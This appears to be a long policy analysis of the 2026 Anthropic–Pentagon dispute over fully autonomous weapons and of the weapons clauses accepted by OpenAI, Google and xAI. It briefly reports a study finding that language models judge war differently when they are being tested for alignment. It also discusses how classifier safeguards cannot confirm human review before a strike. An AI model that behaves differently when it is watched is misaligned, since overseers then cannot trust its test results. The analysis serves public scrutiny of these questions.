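Amodei's other condition was oversight. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and gave CBS News the example of an army of 10 million drones commanded by one person or a small group. Human soldiers have a chain of accountability in which each person is supposed to use common sense, and some may refuse an order. He wanted a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no" when the army is made of drones. He thought Congress should settle such questions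 in the long run, but that Anthropic had to draw a line in the meantime because Congress moves slowly.

Better models would be more reliable, but they would not improve oversight and could make the oversight problem worse. Amodei was worried about a drone army that reliably does whatever one person orders. If reliability is the only reason for the limit, as the company's statement of 27 February suggests, the limit should lapse once the models are reliable enough. On Amodei's fuller account, it should stay until the guardrails also exist, but he did not specify what those would be.

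Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable. He told CBS News that this included prototyping fully autonomous weapons in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but that officials weren't interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning". This is his account, but the offer implies that Anthropic was willing to help develop the weapons it would not yet let the Pentagon field with Claude. The research would also have fitted the Directive fairly well, because prototypes and experiments come before the senior review, and the results might have given the reviewers some of the evidence they would need.

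### The limit beside the Directive

Read literally, the limit covers fewer weapons than the Directive's definition of autonomy. The Directive counts the supervised ship's gun as autonomous, but the limit probably doesn't prohibit it. The limit also applies only to Claude, so Anthropic's terms would not prohibit the Pentagon from building an unsupervised drone that hunts for tanks and running it on other software.

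For the weapons it covers, Anthropic's limit is much stricter than the Directive. Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon can enter service once it has passed its reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency. Anthropic's limit prohibits these weapons outright, with no waiver. If the word "warfare" determines its scope, the limit may also cover software that the Directive excludes because it is not part of a weapon system.

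Amodei's definition omits several things for which the Directive has at least a rule of thumb. Under the Directive, the officer in the earlier example who sends drones after a particular column of eight tanks has selected the target, but would not have done so by naming only a type of tank. Amodei's definition doesn't specify whether choosing a column, a valley or a type of vehicle is enough to keep a human in the loop. It also sets no limit on time or area and doesn't distinguish between attacking people and attacking equipment.

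On the literal reading, Anthropic's limit probably allows a drone with a human supervisor, but jamming can cut the radio link between them. If the drone then keeps choosing targets, it seems to become a fully autonomous weapon. Amodei didn't address this case. A sensible reader would judge the drone by what its designers built it to do after losing contact, as the Directive does.

The definition also sets no requirements for the person who stays in the loop. The Directive requires room for appropriate human judgment, though that standard is vague. An operator who approves 300 strikes an hour without reading them would comply with Anthropic's limit but would have trouble satisfying the Directive.

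### Whether today's models are too unreliable

Anthropic told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It argues that nobody has shown Claude would work in that role, and that software of this type has known weaknesses. It seems right to require proof that a system works before letting it kill people, and the Directive does so too by requiring realistic tests before a weapon enters service.

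The complaint describes some of those weaknesses. Models like Claude can confidently state false things. They also generate output by drawing from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The variation is the lesser problem because engineers can remove most of it by setting a model to always choose its most probable output, though its mistakes will then be more consistent.

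More broadly, ARI contrasts machine-learning systems with older ones such as Aegis and Patriot. The older systems run on explicit if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterward why one made a terrible mistake. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples and can fail without warning when conditions differ from those in its training data. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. An enemy can also cause failures by corrupting the training data or by disguising objects in ways that fool the software.

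This argument applies equally to the small, purpose-built recognition programs in drone seekers, which Anthropic's limit does not restrict. It supports testing all such weapons rigorously, but only partly supports singling out large language models.

The reliability a weapon needs also depends on where it operates. Suppose a model recognizes 99 percent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other trucks for launchers. In a valley with ten launchers and a thousand farm trucks, it would attack about ten launchers and ten farm trucks, so about half its strikes would hit the wrong thing. On open sea with almost no civilian traffic, a similar error rate might be tolerable. Horowitz's preference for "clean" battlefields rests on much the same reasoning. Amodei's "not reliable enough" claim covers both towns and empty stretches of ocean, but it is therefore much easier to defend for towns.

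Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, agreed with him. They told the court that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Both companies compete with Anthropic, though Google is also an investor in it. The letter is the opinion of people who know the technology well, but it does not measure how reliable the AI is.

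This is difficult to measure, but researchers have begun to build tests of how language models behave in simulated wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares how well models follow the legal rules on what a military may attack and how much civilian harm they tolerate. To measure that tolerance, it draws on the "non-combatant casualty value", a concept in military doctrine for how many civilian deaths a commander may risk in a strike. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests models in extreme scenarios to find what they overlook in international law.

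Both benchmarks test the kind of military decisions that commanders and staff officers make. That is relevant to Anthropic's argument because a fully autonomous weapon would have to make some of the same judgments with nobody to correct it. But a model can know the law of war perfectly and still mistake a shovel for a rifle on a blurred video feed. A good result on such a benchmark therefore would not show that a model was fit to control a weapon, though a bad result would count against letting it do so.

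Good results may also mean less than they seem to. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war change when their values are being tested. If so, their scores are a poor guide to what they would do in the field. This supports Horowitz's point that nobody has worked out how to test these models for uses where failure kills people. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because its limit lasts until the models are reliable, and Anthropic needs a trustworthy way to tell when they are.

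The argument is also about the models available when Anthropic made it. Claude Opus 4.6 was then among its newest, and stronger ones have followed. The claim is probably still right for most ground combat, because greater general ability does not show that a model can tell a fighter from a civilian through a drone's camera. But someone has to keep checking it as models change.

Unreliability also affects the weapons that Anthropic accepts. Overton (2026), writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argued in *Anthropic's prospectus* that the company's prospectus for investors shows the limits of both AI safeguards and human oversight. If people are poor at catching a model's mistakes, keeping a person in the loop removes only part of the danger.

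### The objection that nobody proposed such a use

*Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". According to CBS News, officials saw no need for a written limit because internal policy already restricted such weapons. The Fortune commentary went further and accused Anthropic of demanding "contractual veto power". On this view, Anthropic started a dispute over a use it had only imagined.

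Anthropic acknowledged that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Amodei put them at about 1 percent of use cases and told CBS News that he had no evidence that anyone had run into them, though he could not know what the Pentagon was planning. He argued that if the limit had never hindered anyone, keeping it should hinder the military very little.

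Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea of a veto, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions, which he said belong to the military. In the complaint, Anthropic added that its usage policy gave it no way to control or second-guess military judgments. That is a fair answer to the fear that a company might interrupt an operation halfway through, but a contract that rules out a category of use still constrains the military, even if the supplier never sees the individual missions.

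Roff told WBUR that some militaries, "ours included", want systems that can travel to a place without GPS and then select and engage a target on their own. She wasn't talking about Claude, and Horowitz knew of no request to put a language model in such a weapon. So the Pentagon could truthfully deny any current plan to use Claude this way and still have good reason to keep the option open.

Amodei's account of the last drafts suggests that the Pentagon did want to keep the option. He told CBS News that the Pentagon had sent language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but contained qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Toropin and O'Brien quoted Anthropic as saying that the new wording had "made virtually no progress" on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei gave only fragments of the draft, so his description isn't enough to judge the whole clause. If the fragments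 are accurate, however, the Pentagon would have accepted the limit only with the right to set it aside whenever it chose.

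## What OpenAI's clause prohibits

OpenAI publicly ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract sentence it published prohibits much less. That sentence applies only where some other rule requires human control, and it is hard to find a rule that clearly requires it for anything other than nuclear weapons. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models on remote servers, on its own safety software and on staff with security clearances. These arrangements probably restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does, but they don't rule out every autonomous weapon either.

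### The promise and the contract sentence

OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* on 28 February 2026, the day after it reached the deal. The post lists three "red lines". The one on weapons reads "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and has no exceptions. The other two rule out mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions.

The post also quotes what the contract provides on weapons, in three sentences:

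- The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, its operational requirements and established safety protocols.
- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Nor will it take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules.
- Under the Directive, in the version of 25 January 2023, any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous checks and realistic tests before deployment.

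The middle sentence sets the actual limit, and it has two qualifications that the promise lacks. One is the word "independently". Suppose an officer orders a model to destroy the rocket launchers in a valley, and the model finds the launchers and assigns a drone to each. The Pentagon could argue that the model isn't directing the drones independently, because it is carrying out an officer's order. OpenAI could answer that no person chose the individual launchers. The published language doesn't define "independently".

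The condition about human control matters more. A ban that applies only where another rule requires human control prohibits nothing unless such a rule exists. It is like a car rental agreement that forbids speeding only where the law sets a speed limit. On a road without a limit, the customer may drive as fast as she likes. On other roads, the law already requires her to obey the limit, but the agreement also gives the rental company grounds to take back the car if she doesn't.

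Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reached the same conclusion after reading the paragraph clause by clause. They found a constraint followed by an exception that again permits using the system for all lawful purposes. They also quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who thought the contract's only real restriction, apart from obeying the law, was that the Pentagon must follow its own policy. In Howard and Versweyveld's view, the sentence about testing describes the Directive without creating an obligation. Even if it did create one, it would require tests, not a person in the loop.

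### Rules that could require human control

The Directive is the obvious candidate, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a person's approval, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* pointed out. The Pentagon's lawyers could add that the United States has long distinguished judgment from control in its diplomacy at the UN.

Other rules, and some narrower parts of the Directive, come closer to requiring control:

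- The 2022 policy that keeps a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons is the clearest trigger for the clause, but it covers no conventional weapon.
- For semi-autonomous weapons, the Directive says that the operator must keep control of target selection. The clause mentions only autonomous weapons, however, and a weapon whose operator gives up that control becomes an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon can still approve.
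- Some defensive weapons can skip the senior review only if an operator supervises them, but removing the supervisor would trigger a review, not a ban.
- If the "governable" principle, which calls for a way to shut down misbehaving AI, counts as human control, the clause would stop OpenAI's model from directing a weapon that nobody can switch off. It would not require anyone to choose the targets.
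- The officials who approve a particular weapon could insist on a supervisor, and the rules of engagement for an operation could require a person to approve each strike. Such orders might count as "Department policy", but each would cover only that weapon or operation.
- The law of war applies to every weapon, but the Pentagon doesn't interpret it as a ban on weapons that select their own targets.

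Acts of Congress add very little. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says its anonymous contributors know of no rules specifically on autonomous weapons except the Pentagon's own. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, says that only a few statutes restrict which weapons the military may use. They concern things like chemical and biological weapons, and none is relevant to AI. One might argue that the Constitution requires the president or an officer to meaningfully direct autonomous weapons, but no court has considered that question.

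The lawyer illustrated the gap with a deliberately extreme case, in which the Pentagon places autonomous drones in every country in the world and orders them to attack that country's leader if the software decides that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thought that this ought to be illegal but that government lawyers could make a respectable argument that it isn't, even if the drones carried nuclear weapons. A use that is only arguably illegal would not breach a contract that permits all lawful purposes.

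The clause refers to Department policy as well as law, so the 2022 policy should stop OpenAI's model from independently directing the nuclear drones while that policy remains in force. The lawyer's conclusion that the paragraph on autonomous weapons "effectively achieves nothing" is therefore slightly too strong. If the drones carried conventional explosives instead, they would be subject only to the Directive's looser standard.

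### A broader reading of "human control"

OpenAI could argue that "human control" in the contract includes the Directive's standard of human judgment. The contract cites the Directive in the next sentence, which suggests the negotiators had it in mind. Courts also tend to prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect, and the narrow interpretation gives this clause almost none.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood the deal this way. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), he announced on 27 February that one of the company's principles was "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". He said the Pentagon agreed with this principle and already reflected it in law and policy. If both sides believed existing policy contained the requirement, citing that policy would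 have been a natural way to put it in the contract.

On this reading, the clause would apply to every autonomous weapon that the Directive covers. But it would prohibit only those the Directive already prohibits, which are weapons that don't let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. Since a commander can exercise that judgment before launch, OpenAI's model could still select the targets afterward. The clause would let OpenAI terminate the contract if the Directive were violated, because the violation would also breach the contract.

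The rest of the sentence makes the broad reading harder to defend, because it mentions "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". The word "other" implies that directing a weapon also requires such approval, so "human control" probably means something close to a person's approval, which the Directive doesn't require.

Altman's phrase "human responsibility" doesn't require human oversight. Field (2026), in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, contrasted the phrase with Anthropic's demand for oversight. Someone can be responsible for a strike afterward without having taken any part in choosing the target, whereas oversight has to happen before or during the attack.

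Under either reading, the contract sentence would not keep OpenAI's technology from directing an autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's senior review, although the headline's "No use" would.

### Whether an autonomous weapon needs the model on board

In its post, OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons. The most specific of its reasons is that the contract covers only models running in the cloud, on remote servers. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning the model would have to run on the weapon itself.

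Horowitz's argument about jamming supports this, since a drone that depends on a distant server can't choose targets once jamming cuts the link. A large model in a data center would also reply too slowly for a gun defending a ship against missiles.

But many targets are slow or stationary, and many data links stay connected. Astral Codex Ten objected that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon just as a human pilot steers a drone from far away. American crews have flown armed drones over satellite links for decades. If a model took over the crew's job, the aircraft would still need the link, but no person would choose what it attacked.

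A weapon can also split the work between an onboard computer and the cloud. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, some drones of the kind used in Ukraine use a cheap onboard computer to make split-second judgments about whether something is a target, and do everything else in the cloud. A large model could therefore choose a truck and send the truck's position to a drone. A small program on the drone would guide it over the last kilometer, so jamming during that approach would come too late to stop the attack.

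Anthropic had already rejected this arrangement. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reported, citing a source familiar with the talks, a proposal to settle the weapons dispute by keeping Claude in the cloud, where it might combine intelligence before an operation without making the decision to kill. Anthropic's leaders thought modern military networks had blurred the boundary between the cloud and weapons too much for this to work. Drones can operate in networks that include data centers, and the military will want to keep them connected to the most capable models for as long as it can.

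A source who knew the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told Field that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if the last one is made on the weapon. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called the trigger the least AI-like component of an AI weapon when she discussed AI companies' assurances in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*.

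OpenAI is wrong that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment, at least if the term means weapons whose targets no person selects. The restriction on edge deployment is still worth having because it keeps OpenAI's models out of missiles and out of drones that must keep searching after they lose contact, which are among the weapons militaries most want to make autonomous. It does much less to prevent a model from choosing targets for a connected fleet.

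The argument also covers fewer weapons than the promise does. OpenAI promised not to let its technology direct "autonomous weapons systems", which the Directive defines to include weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A weapon supervised from a distance already has a data link, which OpenAI's model could also use.

OpenAI set more precise limits on its role in a Pentagon contest for drone software. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the company had joined a bid in which its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The technology would not control the drones, integrate weapons or select targets. These exclusions are clearer than anything in the published contract sentence, and they don't depend on whether another rule requires human control. After OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", Shoker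 asked whether its policy on the drone contest had changed.

### Safety software and cleared staff

OpenAI's best argument is that it has ways to enforce its terms. Anthropic's ban had been a written commitment that the company couldn't check. OpenAI said it would keep "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack (the protective software around its models), would not supply models without safety training, and could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms.

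The stack includes classifiers, which are smaller models that check the main model's work and can flag or block it. OpenAI also planned to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers involved. It claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. If the software blocks a request to assign drones to targets, the Pentagon can't undo the block by arguing over what "human control" means.

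Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued, in The Decoder's summary, that people can't assume the government will twist the law and OpenAI's contract while also believing that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks a contract alone could restrain a government acting in bad faith. But Anthropic's wording would have helped in a dispute between parties who intend to honor what they signed, because an explicit exclusion leaves less to argue about than a reference to other rules. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time for OpenAI, wrote that the company meant what it said and was not looking for loopholes, though he conceded that the devil was in the details.

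Classifiers are especially limited with autonomous weapons because, according to Field's source, they can't confirm whether a person reviewed the AI's decision before a strike. If the Pentagon asks a model which of six trucks is most likely to be a rocket launcher, the request and the answer may look the same whether an officer reads the result or a drone acts on it. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to know what the model's output is connected to.

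Cleared engineers might know that, especially if they helped build the connection. Contract papers that a news site obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that there was a plan to send them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a 27 February amendment that lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. Their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

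It is therefore unclear whether an engineer who saw the model choosing targets for drones could stop it or only report it. Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted a national security lawyer, who was very skeptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI may block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Field's source said it may not. Barak suggested otherwise, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's contributors thought technical blocks on some lawful uses were the one safeguard that might work, and found it strange that OpenAI hadn't emphasized such a power or published the part of the contract that granted it. Transformer reported that Altman told employees in early March that the company does "not get to make operational decisions". That doesn't quite settle the question, because a company can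 leave individual missions to the military and still build a model that refuses a whole category of work. But Anthropic had drawn the same distinction to defend its own limits.

The Pentagon evidently wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft whose wording it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final text.

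OpenAI's denial is probably accurate, because it is specific and releasing the real contract would expose it if it were false. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with the company. But the 27 February version has a section with the same heading, and the government redacted its contents. Even a rejected draft matters, because it shows that the Pentagon was asking for weaker safeguards in the layer of protection that OpenAI presents as stronger than a written limit.

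OpenAI has not released the full contract. When a member of the public pressed Mulligan on it, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract would clear up its meaning. The layers could be more enforceable than Anthropic's old usage policy, as OpenAI claims, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

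### Changes since February

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract within days, after widespread criticism. The new language, which OpenAI published on 2 March, concerns surveillance. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) welcomed the new terms but argued that words such as "intentionally" could undercut them.

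The published amendment did not change the weapons clause, and a copy of OpenAI's page from August still had the original wording. Claw Times, citing The Guardian, reported that at the start of May the Pentagon named OpenAI among seven companies that had agreed to "any lawful use" in classified settings. OpenAI has continued to describe its limit in the broader terms of its headline promise. In September, its spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement allowed no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He left out the clause's word "independently" and its condition about human control.

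### What Google and xAI accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before the dispute came to a head. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its model, Grok. According to Field, Trump administration official Jeremy Lewin said the deals with xAI and OpenAI included some mutually agreed safety mechanisms. Lewin didn't describe a weapons limit for xAI.

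Under Google's terms, which became public in April, the AI system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to contract language quoted by The Next Web. This clause is broader than OpenAI's because it applies whether or not another rule requires human control, and because it expressly includes target selection, the step at which software chooses what to attack.

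Google's contract is weaker than OpenAI's because it says that the system "should not" do certain things, while OpenAI's says that it "will not". The Decoder described Google's wording as a signal that such a use would be unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not place a person between identifying a target and firing. Tom's Hardware reported that the agreement gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

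Google also promised to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI has the stronger position on technical safeguards, even though its weapons clause covers less than Google's. A Google spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that the company remained committed to keeping AI out of autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

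Google separately entered the $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms and advanced in it. It withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web relayed, though the official explanation was a lack of resources.

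## Why the Pentagon rejected the limit while disclaiming such weapons

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limit because it had decided not to accept any supplier's limits on lawful uses of AI. Its officials also wanted some weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, mainly to stop missiles and drones. Their public disclaimers don't conflict with either aim, because none commits the Pentagon to keeping a person in the loop.

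### What Parnell and Hegseth said

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, posted the best-known disclaimer on X on 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline. According to the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not "want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". He did not call the weapons illegal, and could hardly have done so, since the Directive lets the Pentagon field them after a review. The same day he demanded that the Pentagon be able to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", which would include the weapons he had disclaimed.

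Hegseth went further on 30 April, two months into the war with Iran, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the defense budget. He dismissed the idea that the military might use AI without a human in the loop as "a classic Anthropic talking point", and told Senator Mike Rounds, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made" (official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026).

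Senator Jacky Rosen then asked Hegseth several times to confirm that there always would be. He answered, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." She cited the Directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment. The chairman, Roger Wicker, tried to help by suggesting that the answer was yes, but Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely." He said "AI is not making lethal decisions" only after Rosen objected that this issue mattered more than following the law.

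Such a statement from an official may describe what the military does now, what its leaders intend, or a rule that binds their subordinates. Hegseth was describing current practice, since he kept answering in the present tense when Rosen asked about "always." Parnell stated an intention, as did President Trump, who told Time magazine in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Leaders can change their intentions without breaking any rule. The Directive does bind the military, but it requires room for human judgment and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

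Hegseth came closest to claiming a binding rule when he told Rosen that a human in the loop was "part of our terms of service anyway". The public contract language does not support that. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule requires human control, and the standard in Google's is "appropriate" oversight.

Hegseth's statement probably describes accurately what happened in the bombing of Iran. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cited several sources who said that tools like Claude sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders. But the statement is too broad to describe all American weapons. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects its targets without anyone deciding on each shot. Hegseth's claim is true only if "lethal decisions" means decisions to kill people, or if he does not count older software as AI.

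His appeal to the law adds little because, according to Lyngaas, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where the military may use AI in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Major General Marks also appealed to the law at another hearing, telling senators that any weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. Senator Mark Kelly replied that he was not sure that body of law had dealt with the issue, according to an exchange published by his office.

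### Michael's case against a supplier's limit

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, made the Pentagon's case in the most detail. He first argued that a company should not overrule an elected government. In a post quoted by The Free Press Journal, he wrote that the Pentagon would always obey the law but would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". Hegseth told the senators that accepting Anthropic's terms would be "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at".

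The principle is sound, and some of the Pentagon's critics share it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who attacked the treatment of Anthropic, said at a hearing with Michael on 19 May that a private company should not get to decide the rules. But she thought Congress should set them, and had introduced a bill to do so. The democratic argument supports her position at least as well as it supports leaving them to the Pentagon.

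Hegseth's comparison with Boeing is weaker. Anthropic wanted to exclude a type of weapon, not to choose the military's enemies. Boeing also tests its warplanes for combat, whereas Anthropic had never tested Claude for use in such weapons. And the Pentagon could still buy other software. But Claude was then the only AI model on a number of classified systems, so in the short run Anthropic's refusal could have determined what the military could do there.

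Michael also argued that a supplier's restrictions could fail troops in the middle of an operation. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the "trigger point" came after the raid that captured Maduro, when an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. Michael took this to mean that the company might withdraw the software or "put a guardrail in" to stop an operation it disliked. Anthropic said that account of the exchange was false and that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

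At the May hearing, Kelly asked Michael why troops were still using Claude against Iran if it might refuse an order in battle and get Americans killed (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Michael answered that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic. He said the cloud provider hosting the model had also blocked access to the code, so nobody could change it during a battle.

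That reply undercuts his own argument. If freezing the software removed the danger of interference, the Pentagon could have frozen it and kept the written limit. Michael added that Anthropic's restrictions "could still be built into the code". A model can refuse a request because of its training, but removing the limit from the contract would not change that training. The danger of refusals is a reason to test a model before relying on it, or to buy a different one. Michael drew the second conclusion on a podcast in March, saying he did not want the arms maker Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had Anthropic's "policy bias", Semafor reported.

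Freezing the model would have left the military with an aging one. But it would have addressed the fear of a sudden shut-off better than new contract wording, because a contract would hardly stop a supplier willing to sabotage an operation.

Michael also argued that the terms must be reasonable because every other major AI company had accepted them. Kelly suggested that those companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what they had to agree to. Michael rejected this, then conceded that it might be true of OpenAI.

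### The missile, the laser and the disputed exceptions

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's contract had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He thought it was a contract for an insurance company. He then spent three months in what he called "knockdown, drag-out negotiations", trying to show by example what the military might need.

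One example concerned Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump wants to build partly in space. In the example, China launches a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. Michael told senators in May that an interceptor in orbit would try to hit the missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys and several warheads. A human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye in that time. In an interview that the Associated Press covered (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*), Michael called an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space and target only a weapon already on its way.

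In Michael's other main example, soldiers are asleep on a base when hundreds of drones attack, too many for people to fight off. An AI-guided laser could shoot the drones down by itself, and he asked who could oppose that.

By his account, Anthropic opposed neither and offered separate exceptions for the missile and the drone swarm. But he said that "exceptions doesn't work" and that he could not predict what the Pentagon might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also complained to Pirate Wires about trying to foresee every need of a department of three million people.

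Anthropic disputes parts of this story, above all the terms of the missile exception. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company had said to "just call me every time something happens". Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* dated the exchange to early December. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei wanted officials to check with Anthropic during the attack, while sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered a general exception for missile defense. A defense official instead told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the meeting took place in January and that the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. Anthropic called the story about the phone call "patently false", but Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

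Nobody has published a record of the meeting, and the Pentagon's side has described it inconsistently. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic simply granted the exception, and its article doesn't mention a phone call. Calling a supplier during a 90-second defense would be absurd, so Anthropic is unlikely to have proposed it as a contract term, though Amodei may have said something loose about unforeseen cases. Both sides describe Anthropic as willing to allow missile defense, so the scenario Michael used most often does not explain why the talks failed.

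His point about the future is better, because a list of permitted uses will always omit something, and amending a contract takes time that a military under attack does not have. But a contract can permit a whole category, such as supervised defenses against sudden attacks. For weapons that nobody foresaw, Anthropic's limit could have included an emergency waiver like the Directive's, but the two sides would then have had to agree on who could grant it. If the Pentagon could, it could set the limit aside whenever it wished, and if only Anthropic could, Michael would again have to ask a company for permission.

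Both scenarios are also unusually easy cases for autonomy, because the targets are missiles and drones and the Pentagon can expect few civilians near them. These scenarios support an exception for defense, but not a term as broad as "all lawful purposes", which would also cover a drone sent into a city to find and kill people.

Michael's order of events is also doubtful. He presented the demand for "all lawful use" as a result of his frustration with exceptions, but according to the California court's chronology, the Pentagon made the demand months before the January raid, and so before the December exchange about the missile.

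In May he gave senators a longer list of uses that the contract with Anthropic prohibited: battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptions, and targeting an adversary's military infrastructure. By February, however, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction in that contract except its two bans, so the list explains why the Pentagon wanted to renegotiate but not why it turned down the final offer. The list is also hard to reconcile with reports that Claude was flagging targets in Iran under that contract. Senator Gary Peters pointed out that these restrictions had not been public, and Michael promised to show him the text once the lawyers had dealt with the confidentiality agreements.

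### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

An order that Hegseth signed on 9 January, seven weeks before the break, better explains the rejection. The memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order would have ruled out a supplier's ban even on a lawful use that the Pentagon did not want. Michael therefore could not have accepted a firm exclusion of autonomous weapons without departing from his superior's order, however little he wanted to use Claude in one.

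Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) made a more serious charge, that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment.

The memo's public text does not support that reading. Hegseth never mentioned human judgment, the Directive or autonomous weapons in its six pages, and he repealed nothing by name. There is also a classified annex, so the public text is not the whole order. But the Directive was still in effect in May, according to Lyngaas, and a Pentagon official cited it to him as current policy. That month, Michael also told senators that the Pentagon needed to update it.

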